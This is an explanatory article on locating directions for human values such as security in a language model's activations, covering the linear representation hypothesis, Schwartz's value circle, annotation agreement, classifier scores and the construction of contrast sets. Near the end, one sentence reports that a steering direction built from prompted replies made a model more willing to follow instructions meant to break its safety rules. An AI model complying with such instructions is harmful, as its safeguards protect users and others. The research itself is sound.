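# Finding and Following the Representation of a Human Value in a Language Model

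## What a representation of a value is

A large language model writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers search these for patterns that accompany what a text expresses, such as its language, its mood or the place it describes. They also look for patterns that accompany human values. A value here is a broad goal or principle, such as security or tradition, that guides choices across situations. A representation of a value would be a pattern inside the model that appears across the many different texts expressing that value. Anyone who found one could check how the model handles the value without relying on its answers, and could perhaps change how it does so.

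Take security. Each of these sentences expresses it:

- Nobody in this house goes to sleep until someone locks the front door.
- The country needs an army strong enough to deter an invasion.
- After two coups in ten years, voters chose the party that promised calm.

The three sentences share no noun, verb or adjective, and none contains the word "safe" or "secure". A keyword search would find no connection between them, but a human reader sees one immediately. When a language model processes all three, its internal numbers may also have something in common. That could be the value, but it could also be an anxious tone, the presence of a threat, or the fact that all three are short declarative sentences about people.

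### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to that token's vector. Researchers call the running total for a token its residual stream, and the vector for one token at one layer an activation.

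Because layers draw on earlier tokens, an activation reflects context. The activation for "door" in the first sentence contains some information about the sleeping household and the lock, and it would differ in a sentence about a carpenter. A model with 28 layers computes 28 × 14 = 392 activations for a 14-token sentence, so "the model's representation of this sentence" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies a layer and a token.

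After the last layer the model turns the final activation into a prediction. It holds one vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it multiplies the activation with each of these, entry by entry, and sums the products. A larger sum makes that token more probable:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here x is the text so far, λ(x) the final activation, y a candidate next token and γ(y) the vocabulary vector for that token.

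### The idea that concepts are directions

Most work on values treats activations geometrically. An activation with 4,000 entries is a point in 4,000-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in that space, and the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If security has such a direction, the activations for the three sentences may differ in most respects but all lie further along it than those for comparable sentences without the value. A value direction is a vector that a researcher proposes as the direction for a value.

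The idea grew out of word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "king" from "queen", which suggests a single direction for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that some of this early evidence held up poorly. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on the original tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark.

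The usual formal version comes from Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They separate three things that people mean by a linear representation:

- **Subspace:** the differences between matched pairs, such as king/queen and man/woman, all point the same way.
- **Measurement:** a linear function of the activation predicts the concept.
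- **Intervention:** adding a vector to the activation changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Their argument starts from pairs of outputs that differ in one concept only. Given that the next token is either "king" or "queen", they prove that the log-odds of "queen" equal α(λ · g), where g is the gender direction among the vocabulary vectors and α is a positive number that depends on the pair. A matching direction among the activations does the work of intervention. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, condenses that half into two conditions. For a concept m with direction v, any activation ℓ and any positive α:

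- P(m = 1 | ℓ + αv) > P(m = 1 | ℓ)
- P(z | ℓ + αv) = P(z | ℓ) for every concept z that is causally separable from m

Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A security direction would therefore have to make the model's output more likely to express security without changing its language or grammatical tense.

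The proofs have two limits that matter for work on values. First, they rest on pairs of single tokens, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that this excludes concepts that depend on context, such as truthfulness. Security is surely another, since no one-word swap removes it from the sentence about the front door. Second, the proofs cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers. The survey by Lee and colleagues notes that in one 28-layer model, directions for truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and three other traits worked best at layer 15. Nobody has yet explained this mismatch, so the evidence for a value direction from a middle layer has to come from experiments.

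Park and colleagues show that a model's predictions do not determine the angles between its directions. Researchers often compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they are opposite. Stretching and skewing the space of vocabulary vectors, with a compensating change to the activations, can change these cosines while leaving the model's probabilities exactly the same. Park and colleagues propose a different measure of angle, computed from the spread of the vocabulary vectors, that is meant to put causally separable concepts at right angles. Later work weakened the evidence for this measure, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ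 in which representations count as the same.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature has a direction, is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weak version, that some features have a direction, is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature without one doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues conclude that only a claim about a particular model, layer, feature and set of texts is testable. In a study of values, the general claim that language models represent values linearly is therefore a working assumption. The study can test narrower claims, such as that security has a direction at layer 15 of a given model over a given set of statements.

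Whether researchers find a representation can depend on which feature they look for. In one case, researchers trained simple classifiers on a model that had learned the board game Othello, and the classifiers told black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy. Classifiers trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. A failed search for "security" might likewise mean that the model contains the information but organizes it under different concepts from the researcher's.

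### Two theories of what the values are

Most studies take their categories of values from psychology, most often from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) describes values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles" in people's lives. The original 1992 theory has ten values, which the 2012 paper splits into 19.

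| Value | What a person who holds it seeks | Refined version | Wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independence in thinking and acting | Thought; action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | One value | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | One value | Openness to change / self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | One value | Self-enhancement |
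| Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (borders on security) | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | Personal; societal | Conservation |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping the customs of a culture or religion | Tradition; humility (borders on self-transcendence) | Conservation |
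| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

The values form a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one act can serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but violates conformity. The main oppositions are between openness to change and conservation, and between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) regards some specific conflicts, such as power with universalism or tradition with hedonism, as near-universal. The circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, and Schwartz called his division of it into separate values arbitrary.

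A researcher who averages examples of security into one direction may therefore be averaging several things. The three sentences in the security example follow items in Schwartz's questionnaires about secure surroundings, a country safe from threats and stable government. The locked door belongs to personal security, and the army and the coups belong to societal security. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, societal security strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, but personal security did not predict it at all. Health fits even less well. The older questionnaires counted staying healthy as part of security, but in 45% of 255 samples the health item was far from the other security items.

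The unclear boundaries between values are also a problem for the formal definition. It requires a direction to leave causally separable concepts unchanged, but security and tradition are probably not separable in that sense, because one act so often serves both.

Unlike most lists of concepts, the circle gives a prediction about geometry, that directions for neighbouring values should point in similar ways and directions for opposed values should not. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports this pattern, with high cosine similarity between compatible values and low or negative similarity between conflicting ones. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) used one direction for each of the ten values. Each was the part shared by two other directions, one for the value as the model expresses it unprompted and one for the value as a prompt requests it. When projected onto the two axes along which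 they varied most, which captured 72.5% of the variation, the ten directions clustered by Schwartz's wider groups. The fit to the theoretical circle was moderate for the four groups (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect) and better than chance for the ten values. These results are encouraging, but shared wording could produce some of the pattern. Statements about tradition and conformity use overlapping vocabulary, which would pull their directions together whether or not the model had anything like Schwartz's circle.

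The phrase "value vector" can mislead here. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put about 31.8 million queries to 106 models and also produced a vector for each model, but its ten entries summarise the model's questionnaire answers on Schwartz's ten values. This vector describes the model's output and does not use its activations.

Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, is the other common source. It concerns moral intuitions, and *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) measured five sets of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). Across four studies, liberals (in the American sense) favoured care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five more evenly. PsyPost (2024) describes care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, and the other three as "binding"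 foundations, which hold groups together. Liberty is a later candidate, and the theory's proponents, quoted in BYU-Idaho's textbook chapter *Moral Foundations Theory*, describe their work on it as preliminary.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, note that much of the early research on moral language used Moral Foundations Theory. Schwartz's theory came into use later, with collections of news and manifesto sentences that annotators had marked for its 19 values. The choice of theory affects what a study can find. Stimulation and hedonism, which are not moral concerns, have no corresponding foundation, and neither does security. The sanctity foundation has no exact counterpart among Schwartz's original ten values. Each foundation is paired with an opposite, such as care with harm, so contrasting texts are easy to think of. In Schwartz's theory, the opposite of security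 is closer to a taste for novelty and independence than to danger, so a study that contrasts safe scenes with dangerous ones is not measuring security as Schwartz defines it.

### Four claims a study may make

"We found the model's representation of security" can mean at least four things, each committing the researcher to more than the one before.

The weakest claim is that the value is **readable** from the activations. Lee and colleagues define this to mean that some linear function of the activation predicts the label with an average error below a stated tolerance over a stated set of texts. The test is to fit the function on some statements and score it on held-out ones. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) took its directions from classifiers of this kind, then checked which vocabulary tokens each direction favoured. The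 achievement direction favoured "perseverance" and "persistence", and the hedonism direction favoured "indulge" and "treats".

A direction for pleasure would be expected to produce the word "treats", but so would a direction for dessert. A stronger claim is therefore that the reading is **specific** to the value. Park and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a classifier for French, which could also learn maleness if French texts were disproportionately about men. Similarly, a set of security statements full of burglars and armies would yield a direction that partly represents threat. Some leakage may be unavoidable. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) sets out the widespread account that models fit many features into limited dimensions by using directions that are only almost perpendicular. Testing for specificity means scoring texts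 that share the topic or tone but lack the value, and texts that express other values. A societal-security direction can be expected to respond somewhat to tradition, which is nearby on the circle of values, but a response to stimulation, which is on the opposite side, is a warning.

A direction can be specific on the texts that produced it and useless on paraphrases, unfamiliar situations or other languages, so whether it **transfers** is a separate question. GloVe's fall from 75% to under 30% is an example of failure to transfer, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can drift across layers or languages. For security, one could build the direction from sentences about locks and alarms, check whether the sentence about the coups still scores high, and then try that sentence in Turkish.

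The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction when it answers. A model may represent that a letter expresses a longing for safety without using that representation when the user asks it to correct the spelling. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a feature from its use, and stress that being able to read a feature does not prove that the model relies on it. Testing for use requires changing the activation along the direction and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the feature's activation, the model wrote more about the bridge.

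Evidence that the model uses a representation does not establish the other claims. If a supposed security direction is really a mixture of security and fear, adding it to the activations may well change the model's answers, and the experiment will look like a success. Even all four claims together would not establish the further claim that the model holds security as a value.

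## Deciding what counts as expressing the value

Before looking for a value direction, a researcher has to sort texts into those that express the value and those that do not. The value's name is not enough to sort them by, because "security" could cover a locked door, a standing army, a pension or a strong password. The researcher needs a written rule that a second person could apply to a new sentence and get the same result.

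Borrowing a category from an existing dataset does not remove the problem. Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments*, had people label short arguments with 54 narrow values, most of them from Schwartz's survey, and grouped these into 20 categories. Their category "security: personal" contains five values: a sense of belonging, good health, no debts, a comfortable life, and being neat and tidy. Protection from physical harm is not among them. Keeping one's family secure is listed under benevolence, so the sentence about locking the front door might count as benevolence. Of the 5,020 American arguments in the dataset, 20% are labeled with a comfortable life, 12% with good health and 0.2% with neatness. A "personal security" direction built from these labels would mostly reflect comfort and health.

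### Five ways a text can bear on a value

A text can name a value, describe it, show someone acting on it, endorse it or reject it. The table shows one sentence of each kind for security, with its label under each of four plausible rules.

| Relation | Sentence | Contains the word "security" | States the value in any words | Shows someone pursuing it | Speaks in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
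| Naming | The leaflet lists security as one of ten basic values. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Describing | To care about safety is to prefer a stable life to an exciting one. | No | Yes | No | No |
| Enacting | Marta checked the stove, the back door and the windows before bed. | No | No | Yes | No |
| Endorsing | Keeping its people safe is a government's first duty. | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rejecting | Nobody should give up an adventure just to stay safe. | No | Yes | No | No |

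Each rule selects a different set of sentences, so each would produce a different direction. The rule about stating the value selects texts on the topic of safety, and the sentence against caution would score high on its direction. Adding that direction to a model's activations might make the model discuss safety more without making it favour safety more. The rule about pursuing the value selects stories about careful people, so its direction may partly represent narrative prose. The rule about favour selects exhortations, which tend to contain words like "should" and "duty".

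It also matters whose endorsement of the value counts. In "The minister called safety the first duty of government", the minister endorses security, but the reporter takes no position.

The two main datasets for this work use different rules. Kiesel and colleagues asked annotators to imagine someone arguing for or against a conclusion by giving a premise. For each of 54 values, the annotators decided whether that person, if asked why this is good, might answer "Because it is good to" followed by the value, such as "have a safe country" or "be polite". This rule captures endorsement even when the speaker leaves it unsaid. For example, someone who demands that anyone who commits a crime face prosecution may want a safe country or proper behaviour without mentioning either. The word "might" makes the rule generous, because any value that could plausibly justify the argument counts.

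Scharfbillig and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, labelled 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos in nine languages. Annotators highlighted the shortest stretch of text that expressed one of Schwartz's 19 values and recorded whether the text presented the value as attained or constrained. The guidelines count "We need to do more to protect the environment" as attained because it calls for action. Attainment differs from endorsement. A report that burglaries have left residents afraid to go out presents security as constrained, but its author may care a great deal about security.

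In their study of classifiers for these sentences, Yeste and Rosso merged the two marks into a single label for whether the value is present. A difference in means built on the merged label would average texts about safety with texts about danger. The result could indicate whether a text concerns security, but would be a poor guide to whether the text favours it.

### Choices in a written definition

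A definition has to name a theory and a level of detail. Kiesel and colleagues labelled arguments at the finest level and derived the broader categories automatically, the broadest being a division between values with a personal focus and values with a social focus. Most arguments received both of those labels, so the division hardly distinguishes them. At the finest level, annotators sometimes confused one value with another despite having descriptions of each. Published lists also differ from the theories behind them. Kiesel and colleagues added a category to Schwartz's 19 values for objectivity, which covers being logical and having an objective view. *Steering Geometry* adopted all 20 categories, so the circle it tests contains one value that Schwartz did not place there.

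The definition must also settle whether one text can express several values. Kiesel and colleagues told annotators that one to five values were typical. One argument, that South Africa's COVID-19 lockdown was too strict because the economic damage fell hardest on vulnerable people, has three labels: a comfortable life, a stable society and equality. Sentences in the news and manifesto data have far fewer. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, count about 1.13 values per sentence among sentences with at least one. If texts about a stable society usually concern equality as well, the direction for one value will partly represent the other. *Steering Geometry* tests for this by extracting its directions again from a subset of examples with one label each. The definition should still allow opposed values in the same text, because people often write about the trade-off between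 them, such as privacy against a safe country.

The researcher then has to decide whether the value's opposite belongs to the concept. A text can lack a value, show it being frustrated, or argue against it, and a definition that treats all of these as "not security" groups very different texts. *Steering Geometry* paired each answer that expresses a value with an answer that is neutral about it, so a direction built this way runs from neutral to expressing the value. These pairs don't determine where a rejection of the value should fall, and it may well score high because it shares the topic. One option is to leave rejecting statements out of the construction data and score them afterwards. If they score close to the endorsing statements, the direction represents the topic.

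The writer of a text, an ordinary reader or an expert has to decide the difficult cases. Kiesel and colleagues hired crowdworkers, three per argument, and combined their answers with MACE, a program that estimates each annotator's reliability and weights the answers accordingly. The *ValuesML* team trained its annotators and had experts curate the labels. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) note that researchers usually take a majority vote or have annotators discuss a text until they agree, and argue that this can hide useful information. Their example is the argument that a multi-party system would bring "many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One reader might think this expresses freedom of thought, and another a taste for novelty, which Schwartz counts as stimulation. A vote would record one of these readings, or neither, and would not show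 that readers disagreed.

### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who both answer "no" almost every time will agree almost every time, so raw agreement says little about rare labels. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (2022), a study of euphemisms, gives the general formula:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement among annotators, and D_e is the disagreement expected if they had labelled by chance. A score of 1 means perfect reliability and 0 means none. On the scale used in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), scores below 0.67 are poor and scores from 0.67 to 0.79 are moderate.

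Kiesel and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.49 across their 54 values. They used trial tasks to select the 27 workers who did most of the labelling, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. They attribute most of it to the difficulty of judging 54 values at once.

Suppose that annotators mark a value as present in 20% of arguments. By chance, two of them would disagree on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of arguments. With an alpha of 0.49, they disagree on about 16% and agree on about 84%. Most of that agreement consists of shared "no" answers. When one annotator marks the value as present, the other does too only about 59% of the time. For a value that annotators mark in 2% of arguments, that figure falls to about 50%.

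Alpha can also make labels look less reliable than they are. In *Multi-turn Evaluation*, raters agreed 96% of the time on whether a chatbot referred explicitly to having a relationship with the user, but alpha was only 0.10 because the measure is sensitive to heavily unbalanced labels. A study of a rare value such as humility should therefore report both alpha and how often annotators confirm each other's positive labels.

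Other attempts have also had low agreement. In *Agree to Disagree*, University of Helsinki researchers asked colleagues to assign up to three of 67 values to each passage about AI taken from speeches. They called the agreement "abysmal" on the two subsets with more than one annotator. Switching to another theory does not obviously help. Kiesel and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to classify arguments by moral foundations, which had low agreement because the foundations were vague. *ValuesML* addresses this problem by training annotators, repeatedly revising the guidelines and having experts curate the labels, although Yeste and Rosso still list some subjectivity that they "cannot fully quantify" among the limits of its data. Curation gives each sentence one consistent answer, but a sentence that annotators disagreed about is still a doubtful example of the value.

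### How well classifiers recover the labels

Text classifiers offer a second check on a definition. If a classifier can learn the labels from examples, the labels follow some pattern in the text, though not necessarily the intended one. Researchers usually score these classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positives that it finds). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for all values, so rare values count as much as common ones.

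On the American arguments, Kiesel and colleagues' best classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT, reached a macro-F1 of 0.25 over the 54 values. A baseline that assigned every value to every argument scored 0.16. Over the 20 categories, the classifier scored 0.34 and the baseline 0.28, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over Schwartz's four wider groups, the baseline scored higher, 0.75 to 0.71. The classifier's accuracy over the 54 values was 92%, but accuracy means little when most answers are "no". Its highest F1 for a single value was 0.81, for good health, and it reached 0.78 for personal security, the category that contains good health. In Schwartz's own research, the health item was often far from the rest of security, so the classifier's success with personal security may depend a good deal on recognising medical arguments.

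Yeste and Rosso worked with an English version of the news and manifesto sentences, 86% of which is machine-translated. They fine-tuned a model called DeBERTa on 44,758 sentences and tested it on 14,569, with three training runs for each main setup. It scored an F1 of about 0.73 at detecting whether a sentence expresses any value at all. That is only modestly better than the 0.67 it would get by answering "yes" every time, since 51% of the test sentences express a value.

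Macro-F1 over the 19 values was 0.282 when the classifier assigned a label at a probability above 0.5. Choosing a lower cut-off on separate validation sentences raised it to 0.315 without retraining. Extra features such as word lists and topic models added at most 0.005, which was within the variation between runs, and a combination of three models reached 0.332. Assigning every value to every sentence would score only about 0.06, so the classifiers learned something. The cut-off matters when a classifier labels the texts used to build a direction, because it can change which sentences count as expressing the value.

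The scores for individual values show what the classifiers learned:

| Value | Share of test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.0% | 0.578 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.466 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.5% | 0.218 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.151 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.021 |

Common values generally did better than rare ones, but the two best were rare. Yeste and Rosso attribute this to vocabulary, since texts about nature mention climate and conservation, and texts about tradition mention religion and heritage. Wanting to choose one's own course has no characteristic words. A direction for tradition will probably look successful because any method that picks up religious vocabulary will separate the two sets of texts.

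Four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse on the same task. The best, Gemma 2 9B with 20 worked examples and a filter for sentences without values, reached 0.238. For three of the four models, the best prompts included a one-line explanation of each value. Ministral 8B scored between 0.087 and 0.177 on validation sentences, depending on which of four prompt styles was used. These models had to fit on a single 8 GB graphics card, so their scores are weak evidence of what current frontier models could do. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, the larger Qwen2.5-72B also scored lower than the trained classifiers, even with a prompt that explained Schwartz's circle.

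### What weak labels do to a direction

The damage depends on whether the errors are random. Let μ₁ be the average activation of texts that meet the definition and μ₀ the average for texts that do not. Suppose that a share *a* of the expressing set really meets the definition, and a share *b* of the contrast set does too, by mistake. If the errors are random, the difference in means is

(a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀)

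which points the same way as the correct direction and is only shorter. More data would then give a good estimate in spite of poor labels.

The errors are probably not random. Suppose that the contrast set is clean but the wrong texts in the expressing set are of a particular kind, with an average activation of μ₀ + δ. The difference in means becomes

a(μ₁ − μ₀) + (1 − a)δ

When *a* is 0.6, the second term has a weight of 0.4, and collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce it. For societal security, δ might be whatever distinguishes texts about obeying the law. Yeste and Rosso found that their classifiers often predicted both societal security and conformity to rules for sentences about keeping order and respecting the law, though the annotators had sometimes marked only one. They regard many of these predictions as defensible.

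This affects the evidence about geometry too. *Steering Geometry* reports that directions for neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle point in similar ways, and about 25,500 of its 26,000 examples come from the argument data. If annotators confused neighbouring values with each other, the directions for those values would be computed partly from texts expressing the same value, and that alone would make them similar. Testing on examples with a single label excludes texts labelled with both values, but not texts labelled with the wrong one.

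Weak labels also limit the score that a good direction can reach. Researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a random text from the expressing set scores higher than a random text from the contrast set. If 60% of the expressing set is labeled correctly and the rest is no different from the contrast set, even a perfect direction gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A score of 0.8 could come from a mediocre direction with good labels or an excellent one with poor labels, and only the agreement figures can help tell which.

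Keeping only the texts on which all annotators agreed improves the labels, but it also selects the most explicit texts, where the value's typical vocabulary is likely to be most common. A better approach is to build the direction from the unanimous texts and then score the disputed ones separately. If the direction represents the value as readers understand it, texts that two of three annotators marked should score between those that all three marked and those that none did.

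### Whether the labels measure values at all

Agreement between annotators does not show that their labels capture the value, because they could agree perfectly on a rule that in effect tracks the word "safe". Psychologists say a measure has construct validity when it captures what it is named for. They check whether its items cover the whole concept, and whether its scores follow other measures of the same concept and differ from measures of other concepts. The personal security category has no item for physical safety, so it covers its concept poorly.

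There is modest evidence that the labels relate to each other as Schwartz's theory predicts. After adjusting for how common each value was, Yeste and Rosso found that their best classifier more often confused values that were closer together on the circle, with a correlation of −0.18 between confusion and distance. The ten most confused pairs were on average 3.3 steps apart, against 5.0 expected by chance. The effect is statistically significant but small. In *Beyond Independent Labels* they also trained classifiers with an added penalty for predicting values far from the correct ones on the circle, but this helped no more than the same penalty with the values in random order. A separate step that favoured neighbouring values when choosing the final labels made the results fit the circle better. But that step and the measure of fit both use the circle, so the improvement gives little independent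 support for the theory.

Even if valuing is subjective and people never agree on what counts as security, a model could still have a direction for what a given group of readers sees in a text. The definition of security would then have to include the group. Homayounirad and colleagues regard disagreement about the values behind an argument as natural. If they are right, some texts may have no single correct label, and a study that treats disputed labels as errors is changing labels that aren't wrong.

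The cultural objection is harder to answer. *Steering Geometry* calls the structure of Schwartz's circle culturally universal, but the support for that comes largely from surveys in which people rate their own priorities. Readers in two countries might still find different values in the same sentence. *Values ML*, an earlier preprint of the dataset of news and manifestos, says it is still unclear how the link between abstract values and concrete policies differs between countries. Kiesel and colleagues used only annotators in the United States to label arguments from African, Chinese, Indian and American sources, and they warn that an annotator may misread values implied by a writer from another culture.

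*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) expanded the collection to 9,324 arguments, including 279 from the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic sermons, letters and sayings. Its examples of the value "be just" include an argument against torturing people accused of rape, because many accusations are false, and an argument that it is useless to discuss past slavery because "You cannot blame the grandchildren." Many readers would dispute that the second is an appeal to justice. In the test set of the multilingual data, 28% of the sentences originally in English are labeled as expressing a value, compared with 54% of the translated ones. Yeste and Rosso point out that language varies together with news outlet, topic and annotation team, so it isn't clear how much of this gap is cultural.

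Values also overlap with norms, traits and emotions. "Cyclists must dismount here" states a norm, "Marta is a worrier" a trait, and "The dark stairwell frightened her" an emotion, and all three are close to the value of security. Schwartz defines a value as a goal that guides choices across situations, which helps to exclude cases like a single fright on a staircase. But one sentence seldom gives enough information to apply this definition. If Marta checks the stove, she could be acting on a value, a habit, a trait or a passing fear, so sentences that only show behaviour are the riskiest examples to use for finding a value's direction in the model.

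A researcher can answer these objections by claiming less. A study does not have to settle what security is if it declares a narrow definition and limits its claim to that. For societal security the definition might read:

- The value is the safety and stability of a country or community.
- A statement counts if its author presents this as worth pursuing, in any words.
- Mentions of danger, police or the army do not count on their own.
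- A statement may express other values, which annotators mark separately.
- Statements that reject security do not count, and the study keeps them for a later test.
- Three readers from the country where the text appeared judge it independently, and the study publishes their separate answers.

With this definition, even a critic who understands security differently can test whether a model's activations separate one set of statements from the other. Stating a definition is not enough if the study later reports "the model's representation of security" without qualification, or compares its directions with Schwartz's circle when its categories are not Schwartz's. A definition also doesn't help if annotators cannot apply it consistently, and the only way to find out is to have several people label the same texts before building anything from them.

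## Collecting the statements and their contrasts

After writing the definition, the researcher collects expressing statements, which meet the definition, and contrast statements to compare them with. The value direction is computed from the difference between the model's activations on the two sets, so any other difference between the sets also affects the direction.

The work has five steps:

1. Choose the sources, at least two if possible, so that one can test what the other produced.
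2. Write or gather the expressing statements, and record the source and the situation of each.
3. Choose a contrast, and find or write a contrast statement for each expressing statement.
4. Check the two sets for differences that have nothing to do with the value.
5. Split the texts into a part that builds the direction and a part that tests it.

### Sources of statements

Psychologists have written short statements about most values. *Steering Geometry* used ValueBench, which collects items from 44 questionnaires and records which value each item concerns and whether agreeing with it supports or opposes that value. The items are clear, but there are few of them. After a language model matched them to the 20 value categories and the team dropped the doubtful matches, 911 were left, including 125 for achievement, 68 for personal security and only 10 for societal security. The questionnaires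 are also public, so they are probably in the training data of the model under study, perhaps next to commentary that names the value. Researchers also often use these questionnaires to check whether steering has changed a model's answers, in which case a direction built from the items would be tested on the material used to build it.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, started with a standard set of about 130 vignettes, short invented scenes that each show a breach of one moral foundation or of an ordinary social convention. They had GPT-5-mini write more in the same style, to reach roughly 200 per category and 1,325 in all. The prompt for emotional harm specified single sentences of under 25 words, with twelve scenes in each of ten everyday settings. It excluded physical harm, threats, authority figures and group rivalries, which would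 have brought in other foundations. Experts reviewed every new scene, and in a human evaluation the difference between new and original scenes stayed within a preset margin of 0.4 standard deviations.

This is careful work, but the scenes are narrow. The examples in the paper all begin with "You see" and show people doing something wrong. A "care" direction built from them points towards cruelty as seen by a bystander, and it's unclear whether a letter of thanks to a nurse would score high on it.

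Arguments and posts that people wrote for their own purposes vary much more. *Steering Geometry* took most of its examples from argument data. It turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used the supporting premise as the answer that expresses the value. This yielded about 2.7 examples per argument, since an argument with several labels can appear under each of them.

Such collections come without contrast texts, so the team had a language model write them. Because people wrote all the expressing answers in this part of the data, each direction could contain some of the difference between human and machine prose. To limit this, the team kept the lengths similar (22.2 tokens on average for the human answers, 26.8 for the generated ones) and then had a model paraphrase the questions and both answers. Directions from the paraphrased texts fitted Schwartz's circle as well as those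 from the originals. For the plain difference in means in one 9-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was 0.461 with the original texts and 0.463 with the paraphrases. Wording therefore doesn't explain the pattern among the values. It could still affect each individual direction, because the analysis first subtracts the average of all 20 directions, which removes any effect they share.

With generated text, researchers can produce as many statements as they need and match the two sets closely. But the generator's output determines which aspects of the value are covered, and it may be limited to one meaning of the word or a few stock situations. The ConVA study below shows how severe this narrowing can be. *Steering Geometry* at least used different models for writing the texts and for the experiments, which avoids studying a model with its own clichés.

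The last source is the model's own replies to users' questions. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* collected 26,334 opening questions that bear on Schwartz's values from two large sets of real conversations with chatbots. The model under study answered each question twice, once without instructions and once under a prompt telling it to hold a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then rated each reply on a five-point scale from strongly opposing the value to strongly supporting it, and the paper used these ratings to separate replies that express the value from replies that do not.

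The judge's instructions were to look at intent and behaviour and ignore phrases like "I value". On 300 items, it agreed with three human annotators 91.5% of the time, with agreement ranging from 85% for self-direction to 98% for universalism. The advantage of this source over the others is that its texts are what the model writes when people talk to it.

Because users choose the topics, replies that express a value may also differ in subject from replies that don't. The paper's example of a reply that expresses achievement gives advice on certificates, negotiation and promotion to someone who wants a higher salary. Its example of a reply that does not express achievement answers someone who wants to stop measuring their worth by their productivity, and it rejects achievement instead of merely lacking it. A direction built from many such pairs would separate career advice from emotional support.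 Replies written under a prompt have a further problem, because the part of the direction found only in them made the model follow instructions more in general, including instructions meant to make it break its safety rules.

### What each contrast leaves in the direction

Subtracting one set's average from another's cancels whatever the two sets have in common, so the choice of contrast decides what remains. For example, this statement expresses security: "Dana turned down a better-paid job abroad because her post at the town hall was hers for life."

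| Contrast | Example | What stays besides security |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | The museum opens at ten on weekdays. | People, jobs, money, storytelling |
| Matched neutral text | Dana turned down a better-paid job abroad because the forms arrived a week late. | Caring about something, of whatever kind |
| Opposite value | Dana took a better-paid job abroad because no two days there would be alike. | Dislike of novelty |
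| Another value | Dana turned down a better-paid job abroad because her father needed her at home. | Whatever separates security from benevolence |
| Breach of convention | Dana turned down a better-paid job abroad in green crayon. | Having a serious reason |

**Unrelated text** is the easiest contrast to find and the least useful. Almost any method will separate the text about Dana from the text about the museum, so a high score shows very little.

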